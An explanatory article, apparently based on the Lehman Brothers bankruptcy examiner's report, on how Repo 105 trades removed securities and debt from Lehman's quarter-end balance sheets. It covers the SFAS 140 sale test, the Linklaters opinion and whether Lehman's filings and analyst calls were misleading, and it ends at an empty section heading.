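# Lehman Brothers' Repo 105 and what quarter-end reporting hid from supervisors

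## What were repos and net leverage, and why did Lehman need a lower figure?

Repo 105 was a kind of short-term loan that Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, recorded in its accounts as a sale of securities. Lehman began using it in about 2001 and used it much more heavily at the end of each quarter in late 2007 and 2008. As a result, its published balance sheets showed fewer assets and less debt than the firm was carrying again a few days later.

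Lehman traded bonds and shares, arranged finance for companies and held large positions in mortgages and commercial property. Its parent, Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc., filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Its last annual results, for the year to 30 November 2007, had looked strong, with record revenue of nearly $60 billion and record earnings of more than $4 billion, according to the bankruptcy examiner's summary quoted in Persaud (2010), *Lehman's 'colorable' path to destruction evokes shades of Enron*. In January 2008 its shares traded as high as $65.73.

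Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, was appointed examiner under an order the bankruptcy court made in January 2009. His report runs to nine volumes and 2,200 pages, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of company directors and officers. The Bankruptcy Code required him to investigate Lehman's conduct and finances and to report any fraud, misconduct or mismanagement. The court also wanted to know, among other things, whether there were "colorable" claims that Lehman's directors and officers had breached their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty they owed the company. A colorable claim has enough credible evidence behind it for a court to hear it, but it is not a finding of liability. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) usually writes that a judge or jury could reach a particular finding, and leaves the decision to them.

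Before Lehman collapsed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the whole group through its Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, a voluntary scheme for large investment banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, also monitored Lehman's access to cash. Neither knew about Repo 105, according to Valukas.

Investors depended on the firm's public filings. US law requires companies with publicly traded securities to file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the SEC, and a shorter report, the Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. Each contains a balance sheet for the last day of the period. Lehman filed its 10-K for the year to 30 November 2007 on 29 January 2008, its 10-Q for the quarter to 29 February on 9 April, and its 10-Q for the quarter to 31 May on 10 July. The full balance sheet therefore came out 40 to 60 days after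 the single day it described, though Lehman gave some headline figures earlier on calls with analysts.

### Borrowing through a repo

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns (its assets) against what it owes (its liabilities) and what remains for the shareholders (its equity). The two sides are always equal because equity is defined as assets minus liabilities.

In a repo, or sale and repurchase agreement, one party sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. The difference in price is interest, and the repo is in substance a secured loan. The lender lends slightly less than the securities are worth, in case they lose value, and the gap is called the haircut. The usual haircut on securities that were easy to sell was about 2 per cent in late 2007 and 2008, so a firm borrowing $50 billion would hand over about $51 billion of bonds.

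Valukas works through the effect on a simplified Lehman, ignoring the haircut. These are his figures in billions of dollars, with the smaller lines added together:

| | Before | After a $50 billion ordinary repo | After the cash repays other debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Securities and other positions owned | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Secured lending to others | 350 | 350 | 350 |
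| Other assets | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| **Total assets** | **800** | **850** | **800** |
| Repos and other secured borrowing | 325 | 375 | 325 |
| Other liabilities | 448 | 448 | 448 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Total assets ÷ equity | 29.6 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| (Total assets − secured lending) ÷ equity | 16.7 | 18.5 | 16.7 |

The firm records the $50 billion of cash as a new asset and its duty to repay the cash as a new liability. The bonds stay on its books because it must buy them back and still receives their interest. Assets and liabilities grow by the same amount, and equity doesn't change. If the firm then uses the cash to repay older debts, as in the last column, its assets and liabilities return to their original levels. An ordinary repo can therefore raise the leverage ratios or leave them unchanged, but it cannot lower them.

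Lehman borrowed tens of billions of dollars this way every day. As an investment bank, it had no large base of household deposits to draw on, and its own repo manual described repos as the main instrument US brokers used to finance their holdings. In March 2008 Erin Callan, then the chief financial officer, told analysts that the firm's repos came to $215 billion, excluding those in which it was only passing securities between clients. Such loans fall due quickly and the borrower has to renew them, so a nervous lender can cause trouble just by declining to renew.

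### Leverage, gross and net

Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity. The higher it is, the smaller the percentage loss on assets that would wipe out the shareholders. The simplified Lehman in the table has $800 billion of assets and $27 billion of equity, so a 3.4 per cent fall in asset values would eliminate its equity.

Lehman's ordinary leverage ratio was total assets divided by stockholders' equity. The firm preferred another measure, which it called more meaningful:

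net leverage ratio = net assets ÷ tangible equity capital

Net assets were total assets minus five items: cash and securities set aside for regulatory and similar purposes, securities received as collateral, securities bought under agreements to resell them, securities borrowed, and goodwill and identifiable intangible assets. Tangible equity capital was stockholders' equity plus junior subordinated notes (debt that ranks behind almost all other debt in bankruptcy), minus the same goodwill and intangible assets.

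The deductions made sense because much of a broker's balance sheet consists of a "matched book", in which it lends cash against securities to one client and borrows against the same securities from another. This enlarges both sides of the balance sheet but adds fairly little risk. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, told the examiner that the rating agencies looked at net leverage for this reason. Paolo Tonucci, the treasurer, wrote in September 2007 that Lehman had meant its formula to follow the method of Standard & Poor's, the agency most interested in leverage. But each bank negotiated its own definition with the agencies, so the ratios of different banks were not quite comparable.

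Lehman reported net leverage of 16.1 for the end of November 2007, 15.4 for the end of February 2008 and 12.1 for the end of May. Ordinary leverage was much higher. On a call in June 2008, Callan gave it as under 25 and net leverage as under 12.5 for the same date.

Net leverage was a crude measure. A September 2008 report by the SEC's inspector general, which Valukas quotes, raises two objections to leverage ratios in general: they treat a dollar of US Treasury bonds and a dollar of emerging-market shares as equally risky, and a limit on leverage gives firms a reason to move assets off the balance sheet. People inside Lehman saw the first problem too. Clement Bernard, finance chief of the Fixed Income Division, wrote in February 2008 that the firm wanted to move away from net leverage but could not until it held fewer mortgages and less real estate. Valukas infers that a measure that ignored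 the quality of assets suited Lehman because its assets were getting worse.

### Why the market wanted less leverage

Until mid-2007, outsiders who followed Lehman paid most attention to its revenue and profit. Then losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) spread to the markets where banks sold loans packaged as securities. Banks that had counted on selling their loans had to keep and fund them. Analysts and rating agencies began to ask how large each bank's balance sheet was, what was on it and how little equity supported it.

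The change came as Lehman was becoming more willing to let its leverage rise. Management had cut leverage between 2003 and 2006, and believed that this had helped to win better credit ratings in 2005. By September 2007 it was telling the board's finance and risk committee that it was comfortable with higher leverage, now that it had agreed better measures of capital with regulators and rating agencies. That same month Ian Lowitt, a senior executive who later became chief financial officer, wrote that he was more worried than Chris O'Meara, then the finance chief, about how the market would react to the leverage figure. His concern proved justified. In March 2008 Bear Stearns, a smaller rival, came close to collapse, and in April an analysis by Callan showed Lehman's net leverage moving back towards the high end of its peer group. After a meeting with the fund manager Fidelity in May, Callan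 warned Fuld that sceptics were concentrating on the balance sheet and that the firm had to deliver the reduction that quarter.

A poor ratio could also cost Lehman money directly by lowering its credit rating. Some of its derivative contracts (agreements whose value depends on the price of something else) allowed the other side to demand more collateral if an agency downgraded the firm. On 30 June 2008 Lowitt estimated that Lehman would have to post $1.7 billion for a downgrade of one notch, the smallest step on the scale, and $3.4 billion for two. Lehman's balance sheet a month earlier had shown $6.5 billion of cash and cash equivalents, though the firm also owned securities that it could sell or pledge. A few days later Lowitt wrote that a downgrade would also affect credit lines and the willingness of others to lend to Lehman, even against security. This may have been a greater threat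 than the collateral demands, because Lehman relied on repos for funding.

### Why Lehman could not simply sell

A firm can lower its net leverage by shrinking its assets or adding equity. By January 2008 Fuld had ordered a firm-wide reduction, aiming to halve Lehman's positions in commercial property, residential property and leveraged loans (loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt). Lehman's staff called these assets "sticky" because the firm could sell them only at a substantial loss. An internal schedule from January 2008 listed $115.9 billion of illiquid assets in the Fixed Income Division, including $55.7 billion of real estate. A later schedule, for the quarter to the end of February, still listed about $109 billion, and the division finished that quarter $15 billion over its limit of $223 billion.

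Callan estimated in April 2008 that getting rid of $22 billion of illiquid assets would cost about $750 million, more than the firm's net income of $489 million for the quarter just ended. Such a loss would also reduce equity, which would offset part of the fall in net leverage. The simplified Lehman in the table could bring its net leverage from 16.7 down to 15 by selling $45 billion of assets at book value. At the discount implied by Callan's estimate, about 3.4 per cent, the same sales would reduce equity by $1.5 billion and net leverage would fall only to 15.9, less than half the improvement.

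Lehman carried its inventory at its own estimates of value, known as marks. Selling one building or pool of loans well below its mark would also have cast doubt on the marks for similar assets it still held. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, told the examiner that selling at a discount could have revealed that Lehman "had a lot of air in [its] marks".

New equity would have had neither drawback, and it works faster. The simplified Lehman reaches a net leverage of 15 with $3 billion of fresh capital if it uses the money to repay debt. Fuld nonetheless wanted to sell assets. In September 2009, a year after the bankruptcy, he told the examiner that raising equity presented "a perception issue", presumably that investors would read it as a sign of distress, and that it would have lowered the ratio without really fixing anything. He had a point, since the sticky assets would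 still have been there, losing value, but equity absorbs such losses. Lehman had changed course by 9 June 2008, when it announced a capital raise on the same day as a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion.

On 10 February 2007, some months before the market began to focus on leverage, Joseph Gentile, a finance officer and Bernard's predecessor in the Fixed Income Division, sent the firm's financial controller a memo about its commercial mortgage securities and subprime loans. He wrote that selling them before the end of the quarter would cause large losses and suggest to the market that Lehman had a serious problem with its mortgage and property holdings. He asked the controller to raise the firm's internal ceiling on Repo 105 instead.

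## How did Repo 105 turn a loan into a sale?

Gentile wanted more Repo 105 because it took securities off the balance sheet without the loss a real sale would have caused. For the seven to ten days a deal usually lasted, Lehman's balance sheet left out both the bonds and the obligation to repay the cash.

Repo 105 relied on SFAS 140, a US accounting standard that dates from September 2000. John Feraca, who ran Lehman's repo desk, told Valukas that managers from the New York and London offices met soon afterwards to work out how the firm could use the standard to manage its balance sheet. The group included people from the treasury, legal, compliance and accounting policy departments, and met over several months. Lehman took the idea to its outside auditor before adopting it. Feraca's superior, John Coghlan, remembered that Lehman also acted because senior managers had noticed rival investment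 banks already doing something similar. Lehman began with bonds and added a version for shares, Repo 108, in May 2006. Valukas uses "Repo 105" for both because Lehman applied one accounting policy to them.

### The test for a sale

Under SFAS 140, a firm that transferred a financial asset could record a sale only if it had given up control of the asset. Paragraph 9 set three conditions, and the firm had to meet all of them:

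- Isolation: the assets are presumed to be beyond the reach of the seller and its creditors, even if the seller goes bankrupt.
- Free use: the buyer may pledge or exchange the assets, and no term of the deal both restricts that right and gives the seller more than a trivial benefit.
- No effective control: the seller does not keep control through an agreement that both entitles and obliges it to buy the assets back before they mature, or through a power to make the holder return particular assets. (There was an exception for "cleanup calls", which let a firm gather in the last remnants of a pool of loans.)

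A repo that met all three conditions counted as a sale combined with a forward contract, a commitment to buy something later at a price fixed now. A repo that failed any of them counted as a secured borrowing. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) noted in its standard that most firms in the repo market were not used to recording repos as sales, and that switching would substantially change their reported finances.

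Of the three conditions, free use was the easiest for Lehman to meet, because its standard repo contract let the buyer do as it liked with the securities. Lehman set out two further safeguards in an internal presentation of July 2006. When the trade went through Euroclear, a company that holds and transfers securities for banks, the buyer's option to re-use the securities was switched on. For shares, Lehman made sure that the voting rights had passed to the buyer.

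### Giving up control by taking less cash

Lehman relied on the FASB's explanation of the condition on effective control, in paragraphs 217 and 218. On its own, the condition seems to rule out sale treatment for every repo, since the seller always has both a right and a duty to buy the securities back. But in its explanation, the Board considered what that right would be worth if the buyer failed to return the securities. It concluded that the right was assured only if the seller held enough collateral throughout the deal to fund "substantially all" of the cost of buying identical securities elsewhere. In a repo, the seller's collateral is the cash it has received.

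Suppose a bank hands over bonds worth $100 for $98 in cash, and the buyer never returns them. The bank can buy the same bonds in the market with the $98 and only $2 of its own money, so in practice it never lost control of them. If it had received only $50, it would depend on the buyer for half the bonds' value. The FASB reasoned that a seller this exposed has given up its assets, regardless of the contract's repurchase terms.

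The Board did not set an exact dividing line. It wrote that interpreting "substantially all" took judgement, and offered a guideline for deals in securities that are easy to obtain, where the parties revalue the collateral daily and can use it quickly after a default. Such deals typically fell clearly within the guideline with as much as 98 per cent collateral for a firm agreeing to repurchase, or as little as 102 per cent for a firm lending securities. The 98 per cent figure reflects the usual haircut on a repo. The 102 per cent figure is higher because a firm that lends securities asks for collateral worth slightly more than they are. The Board believed other arrangements typically fell "well outside that guideline".

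The usual 2 per cent haircut put Lehman's ordinary repos at the 98 per cent mark. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, so the cash covered 95.2 per cent of their value. In a Repo 108, with $108 of shares, it covered 92.6 per cent. (Measured against the securities, the haircuts are 4.8 and 7.4 per cent, but Valukas rounds them to 5 and 8.) Under Lehman's accounting policy, a firm kept control of the securities if it had enough cash to fund substantially all of the cost of replacing them. Lehman treated the 5 per cent shortfall as leaving it without the means to replace the securities, and therefore as giving up control of them.

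The Board's remark about other arrangements invites Lehman's reading, which Valukas describes as consistent with the standard and with the guide the FASB's staff wrote to accompany it. Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, was comfortable with the policy. But Lehman relied on a number where the Board had asked for judgement. Its inference works only if 98 per cent of the cost is "substantially all" of it and 95.2 per cent is not, and paragraph 218 does not establish that the line falls between those figures.

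The number was also somewhat flexible. Lehman Brothers' accounting policy manual allowed staff to count a trade as a Repo 108 with only $107 of shares. Edward Grieb, the financial controller to whom Gentile had written, had cleared the lower figure. For shares, a shortfall of 5 or 6 per cent left Lehman in control, while for bonds 5 per cent was enough to lose it. That difference is hard to explain if the test is whether the cash would buy replacements, because a missing $5 is the same obstacle in either market. The real basis may have been how the haircut compared with what lenders usually ask, since the July 2006 presentation describes 105 and 108 per cent as above the "normal market haircut". But paragraph 218 is about how much of the replacement cost the cash would cover, which is a different matter.

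Lenders demand bigger haircuts when they lose confidence in a borrower or in the market. In late 2007 and 2008, Lehman often faced haircuts of 6.5 per cent or more on its Repo 105 trades, and Valukas thinks haircuts on its other repos could have been rising too. If a 5 per cent haircut means that the borrower has given up control, an ordinary loan would count as a sale as soon as a nervous lender asked for 5 per cent, and a firm's debts would begin to leave its balance sheet as its credit got worse.

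Lehman also largely chose this exposure. Feraca told the examiner that the banks on the other side did not usually require the larger haircut. Lehman offered it because it wanted the bonds off its balance sheet. The guideline in paragraph 218 used the amount of collateral as evidence of whether a seller still controlled its assets. The haircut is much weaker evidence when a firm chooses it to pass the test. The FASB has since changed the standard.

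### A sale under English law

Whether assets are isolated from a seller's creditors is mainly a legal question, and US auditing guidance treated it as one. An auditor would usually need a true sale opinion, a letter from lawyers stating that the assets are legally beyond the reach of the seller and its creditors. Lehman wrote in its policy manual that "we generally cannot obtain a true sale opinion under U.S. law", and five former employees told Valukas the same.

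US law did not consistently treat repos as either sales or loans. Valukas mentions a federal court in New York that treated a repo as a sale in 1998, in a dispute over how one party had disposed of the securities. Four years earlier, in a tax case, the Supreme Court had decided that repos were loans, partly because the borrower kept receiving the interest on the bonds throughout, as Lehman did in Repo 105.

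Lehman went instead to Linklaters, a London law firm, which first gave it an opinion in May 2001 and updated it in 2004 and 2006. Valukas could find only the last version, dated 31 May 2006 and addressed to Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, the group's London broker. Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006) addresses only whether English law treats a transfer of securities under this agreement, a standard contract for international repos, as a sale or as a charge. A charge secures a debt, and the borrower keeps a property interest in the asset and can demand it back once it has paid.

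Linklaters concluded that the transfer was a sale, mainly because the contract required the buyer to return only "equivalent" securities, of the same kind and amount, rather than the ones it had received. The buyer did not have to keep those securities apart from its own assets, and it could sell them. The seller therefore had no claim to any particular bond, only a contractual right to be supplied with similar ones, which is inconsistent with a charge. The interest on the bonds did not alter this, because the buyer had to pay the seller an equal sum but did not hold the interest in trust. With shares, the seller could direct how the buyer voted, but only if the buyer still had them.

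As Linklaters pointed out, English courts look at the substance of a deal and not just its label, but by substance they mean the legal rights the parties have agreed. A Repo 105 transaction could therefore be a sale under English law even though its cash flows were those of a week-long loan.

The letter assumed that the securities were liquid, so that the seller could easily buy the same kind elsewhere. If they were very hard to find, money would not compensate a seller whose buyer defaulted, and a court might order the buyer to deliver them. The seller would then have a property interest in the securities, which would weaken the argument for a sale. Lehman's policy therefore allowed only assets with a proper market and a verifiable price. It mostly used government or agency debt, and a check in May 2008 found that nearly 95 per cent of the securities in Repo 105 trades had investment-grade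 ratings. Staff looked into adding some highly rated mortgage securities in August 2007, but Lehman could not find banks willing to take its less liquid holdings.

Repo 105 could not remove the hard-to-sell mortgages and property loans that made Lehman want a smaller balance sheet. It removed some of the firm's best assets for a week, so the remaining assets were, on average, harder to sell.

Linklaters based its letter on the standard contract alone and had not examined any actual trade. Its opinion covered only English law and assumed that no foreign law would affect the result, that the seller owned the securities when it transferred them, and that the contract was not a sham. Whether ownership of a given security had really passed depended on the law of the place where the security was held. Linklaters did not discuss SFAS 140 or US accounting. It also did not discuss the seller's bankruptcy,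 which the isolation condition expressly mentions, although a seller that has disposed of its whole interest in a bond leaves its creditors little to claim. The analysis did not rely on the 5 per cent haircut, so an ordinary repo of liquid bonds under the same contract, with a 2 per cent haircut, was equally a sale under English law.

Linklaters also wrote the letter for LBIE's benefit only and allowed nobody else to rely on it, though Lehman could give its auditors a copy "for the purpose of preparing the firm's balance sheets". The lawyers thus knew that the opinion would be used in preparing the accounts, but they gave no view on whether the accounts would be right. According to a *Legal Week* story summarised in ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, there was no suggestion that Linklaters had acted in conflict with UK law.

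Since the opinion was for LBIE, Lehman's London company, the trades had to go through LBIE. When LBIE owned the bonds, it transferred them to another bank itself. When a Lehman company in New York owned them, that company passed $105 of bonds to LBIE in an internal repo with no haircut, and LBIE passed them to a bank in Europe for $100. The parent company gave LBIE the missing $5 so that it could pay the New York company the full $105. When the deal ended, LBIE bought the bonds back and returned them. The parent published one set of accounts for the whole group, so the bonds left the group's balance sheet whichever company had owned them.

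In March 2008 Lehman failed to deliver on $3 billion of Repo 105 trades with the Swiss bank UBS. Michael McGarvey, a finance officer in the Fixed Income Division, blamed the time difference, because the London desk could agree a trade before the New York bonds had reached the right account. At the three quarter-ends from November 2007 to May 2008, US companies in the group supplied between a fifth and a third of the Repo 105 total, with a peak of $14.9 billion.

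The transfer of US bonds to London was probably the weakest part of the legal case. Linklaters had assumed that the seller owned what it was selling. LBIE's ownership of the New York bonds depended on an internal repo from a US company, and Lehman knew that US lawyers would not generally certify a repo as a true sale. Feraca could not recall anyone analysing whether the internal repo complied with Lehman's own policy, and he said "there was never any angst about it" when discussing the gap between English and American law. Grieb knew that Lehman had no US opinion and that US securities were moving to London solely for Repo 105. He told Valukas: "It never raised a concern because I never linked the issues in my head."

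Lehman did enforce some limits. In April 2008 a colleague asked whether Lehman's Australian company could pass its securities through LBIE in the same way. Marie Stewart, the firm's head of accounting policy, refused to approve it "even if it technically works."

Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140. The claims he was examining depended on whether Lehman should have disclosed the transactions, and he concluded that those claims could be valid even if the accounting was technically correct.

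### The entries

Lehman's accounting systems recorded every repo as a loan. Staff known as product controllers then made further entries by hand to record each Repo 105 as a sale.

Suppose a firm has $500 of assets, including $105 of bonds, and $20 of equity. It raises $100 on the bonds for a week, through either an ordinary repo or a Repo 105, and uses the cash to repay other debts. (For simplicity, both use the same $105 of bonds.)

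| $ | Before | Ordinary repo: cash arrives | Ordinary repo: cash repays debt | Repo 105: cash arrives | Repo 105: cash repays debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 | 5 |
| Bonds | 105 | 105 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Other assets | 390 | 390 | 390 | 390 | 390 |
| **Total assets** | **500** | **600** | **500** | **500** | **400** |
| Repo debt | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
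| Other debt | 480 | 480 | 380 | 480 | 380 |
| Equity | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total assets ÷ equity | 25 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

As in the earlier table, an ordinary repo leaves leverage where it started once the firm has used the cash to repay debt. In a Repo 105, $105 of bonds leave the balance sheet and $100 of cash replaces them. The firm has also contracted to buy $105 of bonds for $100, so it records the contract as a $5 derivative asset. The sale has kept a new $100 debt out of the accounts, but total assets and leverage have not yet changed.

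Total assets fall to $400 and leverage to 20 when the firm uses the cash to repay other debts. The firm in the last column still owes $480, but its balance sheet shows only $380 because it leaves out the $100 the firm must pay to get its bonds back.

Valukas applies the same steps to the simplified Lehman described earlier, using $50 billion of Repo 105 and leaving out the derivative. Total assets fall from $800 billion to $750 billion, and net leverage falls from 16.7 to 14.8. Selling $45 billion of illiquid assets at a discount would have reduced net leverage only to 15.9.

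There is strong evidence that Lehman did repay other debts. Two former controllers and a senior vice president in the finance division said that it used the cash to pay liabilities or business expenses. Lehman's filings support their account. At the ends of three quarters, it had between $38.6 billion and $50.4 billion of Repo 105 outstanding but reported at most $7.6 billion of cash. Its ordinary repo balances also fell sharply at the same dates. When a Repo 105 ended, Lehman borrowed elsewhere to repay the cash with interest, and the bonds and the debt returned to the balance sheet.

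The derivative is hard to reconcile with the argument that Lehman had given up control. Lehman argued that its right to recover the bonds was not assured, yet in the policy's own example it valued that right at the full $5, as if recovery were certain. A defender could correctly answer that paragraph 218 concerned how much of the replacement cost the cash would cover, not how likely the buyer was to default. But this also shows that the test had little to do with whether Lehman expected its bonds back. Even more oddly, Lehman recorded the interest it paid as an expense in its income statement while leaving the loan off its balance sheet.

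According to Ernst & Young's working papers from the spring of 2008, these derivatives were worth $4.8 billion in total, nearly a tenth of the $49.1 billion of Repo 105 outstanding at the end of February. The typical haircut therefore seems to have been well above the minimum.

### What it cost and what it was for

Lehman could have borrowed the same money more simply through an ordinary repo. It used the same contract for both, and could have used the same securities. According to Feraca, most of the counterparties would do either kind, though fewer banks were willing to do a Repo 105. The main Repo 105 counterparties in 2007 and 2008 were Mizuho, Barclays, UBS, Mitsubishi and KBC, and some of them cut back during 2008.

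An ordinary repo would also have been cheaper. Lehman had to fund Repo 105's larger haircut itself, out of equity or long-term debt, both of which cost more than repo borrowing. On $50 billion, three extra percentage points of haircut came to about $1.5 billion. Repo 105's interest rate was also higher, even though a lender with more collateral is safer and should charge less. Valukas checked whether the longer term could explain this, since most ordinary repos lasted only overnight, but he found that overnight rates in this period were as likely to be above the one-week rate as below it. The lenders probably charged more because they knew why Lehman was asking. "Everyone knows 105 is an off balance sheet mechanism", McGarvey wrote in January 2008, and he complained that the lenders wanted ridiculous rates as a result.

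Valukas found it hard to measure how much more Lehman paid, because so many things affect a repo rate. Trade lists for one week in March 2008 give 2.73 per cent for a deal with Mizuho, and 2.75 and 3.10 per cent for two with UBS. Kaushik Amin, who ran the Liquid Markets group in the Fixed Income Division, considered the extra cost negligible, and a rough calculation supports him. Even half a percentage point on $50 billion for ten days comes to about $7 million, on top of the cost of funding the haircut. Repo 105 was an expensive way to borrow, but it shrank the balance sheet for far less than the $750 million that Callan expected to lose on selling illiquid assets.

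When Valukas pressed former employees for a legitimate business purpose, several, including Coghlan and Mark Gavin, who worked on LBIE's financing desk, answered that Repo 105 also provided short-term funding. A member of the balance sheet group recalled that in about 2005 O'Meara asked Feraca to write a business justification, which argued that the transactions had a valid purpose if they were a normal, constant source of funds. Repo 105 did raise cash, but the need for funds does not explain why Lehman chose it over an ordinary repo, in which the same bank would have lent against the same bonds for less. Gavin and Coghlan both accepted that an ordinary repo was cheaper.

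Other witnesses did not mention funding as a motive. Gentile said that the only purpose was balance sheet relief. Martin Kelly, who succeeded Grieb as controller in December 2007, said that "there was no substance to the transactions". Testimony given a year after a bankruptcy can be self-serving, but documents from the time support it. Valukas found many that discuss using Repo 105 to meet balance sheet and leverage targets, and few if any that mention another purpose. In February 2008, one trader explained it to a colleague as a way to repo a position for a week and have it count as a true sale, "to get rid of net balance sheet". The day before, with the quarter about to close, Amin had asked a colleague to find another $2 billion of reductions, through Repo 105 or real sales, and told him that the cost was irrelevant.

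## Were Lehman's filings misleading?

Lehman's annual report for 2007 and its first two quarterly reports for 2008 do not name or describe Repo 105. An omission does not by itself make a filing misleading, but Lehman also used these filings to explain how it accounted for repos and to recommend net leverage as a measure of its borrowing. Readers could not have understood either statement correctly without knowing about Repo 105. Valukas concluded that a judge or jury could find the filings materially misleading.

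### What a reader could find

In all three filings, Lehman wrote in its accounting policies (the first note to its accounts) that it treated repurchase agreements as "collateralized agreements and financings for financial reporting purposes", and that government and agency securities backed most of them. Lehman accounted for its ordinary repos this way, but not for Repo 105, which used the same contract and mostly the same kinds of bond. It did not mention this exception, which came to $49.1 billion at the end of February 2008.

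The note's subject was Lehman's treatment of repos, and recording some of them as sales was part of that treatment. It is therefore a strained reading to say that a repo recorded as a sale was no longer a repo for reporting purposes and that the note was correct about the rest, though Lehman could perhaps have argued this. Andrew Keller, a partner at Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, the law firm that advised Lehman on its disclosures, did not read the note that way either. He told Valukas he had always assumed that repos were secured financings, which was the general rule and the policy stated in Lehman's notes.

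Lehman disclosed that it recorded some transfers as sales under SFAS 140, but only for securitisations. In a securitisation, a firm moves a pool of loans to a separate entity, which sells securities backed by the pool. An analyst who searched the 10-K for SFAS 140 would have found these disclosures but nothing about Repo 105.

The published figures would have done little to reveal Repo 105. Lehman had already used the cash from the trades to repay other debts, so its reported cash did not jump. It recorded its right to get the bonds back as a derivative, but published only totals for derivatives. The 10-K for 2007 showed $44.6 billion of derivatives and similar contracts, and that total included roughly $4 billion from Repo 105. Kelly, the controller, told Valukas that "you could not have known about Repo 105 from risk disclosures".

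The list of securities Lehman owned was no more useful, because it used very broad categories and gave balances for a single day. A bond that had left for a week looked the same as one Lehman had sold for good. Lehman also stated in the 10-K that it had pledged about $63 billion of its own securities to lenders who were free to sell or repledge them. Repo 105 lenders could do the same, but Lehman left the bonds it had transferred to them out of the figure because it counted those bonds as sold.

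In its 10-K for 2006, Lehman warned that its balance sheet could be larger on other days than at the end of a quarter or year. It reported that net assets at quarter-ends had been about 5 per cent below the monthly average over the past four quarters, and about 6 per cent below it over the past eight. Lehman did not explain the gap, but readers could tell that the published figure was flattering. Lehman dropped the warning from its 10-K for 2007 and left it out of the next two 10-Qs, just as its use of Repo 105 was growing. This omission is the hardest to excuse, because Lehman had already written the warning and needed no opinion on SFAS 140 to repeat it.

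### The duty to describe known obligations

US filings must include a section called Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the figures in words. According to SEC guidance, the section is meant to let investors see the company through the eyes of management. Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires managers to identify known commitments, events and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially change the firm's liquidity (its ability to find cash when it needs it).

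Under the SEC's 1989 guidance, managers must disclose a known event that is reasonably likely to happen, unless they determine that a material effect on the firm's finances is not reasonably likely. Lehman's repurchases of its bonds were more than reasonably likely, since it had signed contracts to make them, usually within ten days. The size of the effect is more open to argument. At the end of May 2008, Lehman owed $50.4 billion on Repo 105 trades, more than the $45 billion liquidity pool it announced to analysts in June. But it did not have to repay the whole sum from that pool, because each repayment brought back bonds that Lehman could pledge in an ordinary repo to borrow most of the money again, as it had done after earlier quarter-ends.

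That reply holds only while lenders are willing to lend. After Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, investors were trying to judge whether lenders would keep lending to Lehman, and the firm's treasury staff were estimating how a downgrade would affect its access to funds. Valukas wrote that the MD&A should have covered the timing and amount of the repayments, their effect on Lehman's ability to borrow and on its credit rating, and the business purpose of the arrangement. Lehman would have had difficulty explaining that purpose, since its staff struggled to name one that an ordinary repo could not have served more cheaply.

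Item 303 also requires a separate discussion of off-balance-sheet arrangements, including any known event that is likely to make them less available. Lehman knew of such events. In September 2007 its staff reported that the Belgian bank KBC could no longer finance agency bonds through Repo 105. They counted only three banks left for this business and warned that Lehman should not rely on them to keep taking everything it offered. On 3 April 2008, six days before Lehman filed its first 10-Q of the year, senior managers exchanged e-mails about a bank that had refused to renew its trades. Unless Lehman found a replacement, its net assets at the next quarter-end would be higher. Investors could not know that the reported ratio depended on a few banks agreeing to Repo 105 trades each quarter-end.

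A more general rule, SEC Rule 12b-20, requires a company to add any material information needed to keep its statements from misleading. Federal courts in New York have held that a company that chooses to speak on a subject must be accurate and complete about it. Lehman chose to discuss net leverage and called it "more meaningful" than the ordinary ratio. Under this rule, it needed to add that part of the reduction in net leverage would last about a week.

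### What executives told analysts

Lehman gave analysts the same figures on calls, usually weeks before the filings. On 18 March 2008 Callan, the chief financial officer, said that Lehman had been trying to give analysts "a great amount of transparency on the balance sheet". She told them that the firm had deliberately lowered net leverage from 16.1 to 15.4 over the quarter and would keep selling assets to lower it further. She did not mention that Repo 105 had grown by $10.5 billion over the same period.

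Valukas's financial advisers recalculated Lehman's leverage ratio as if it had used ordinary repos, and got 17.8 for the end of November and 17.3 for the end of February. Lehman had therefore reduced its leverage by 0.5 rather than 0.7, and the February ratio was still above the 16.1 that Callan had given as the starting point.

On 9 June, Callan said that Lehman had cut its net assets by about $60 billion in one quarter, much of it from less liquid assets. An analyst at Merrill Lynch asked how she would answer critics who assumed that Lehman had sold whatever was easiest to sell. She gave examples of commercial and residential loans that Lehman had sold. Her answer was less false than it might seem, because Repo 105 had grown by only $1.3 billion between the two quarter-ends and so explains almost none of the $60 billion. But Lehman had taken another $50 billion of liquid securities off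 its balance sheet for a few days, and the analyst had asked about this kind of asset.

A week later an analyst asked Ian Lowitt, who had just replaced Callan, whether Lehman had made its sales evenly over the quarter or mostly early or late. Lowitt said the sales "were spread over the whole quarter". This may have been true of the loans and securities that Lehman had really sold, but its use of Repo 105 doubled in the final month, from $24.7 billion on 30 April to $50.4 billion on 30 May. Lehman counted these trades as sales in the accounts that produced the ratio, but Lowitt seems to have left them out when he described the timing of its sales.

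Buckingham Research, a brokerage firm, told clients that, according to Lehman's management, much of the reduction had come from riskier and less liquid assets rather than high-grade securities. CreditSights, a credit research firm, considered the lower leverage positive for Lehman's ratings.

### Was the difference material?

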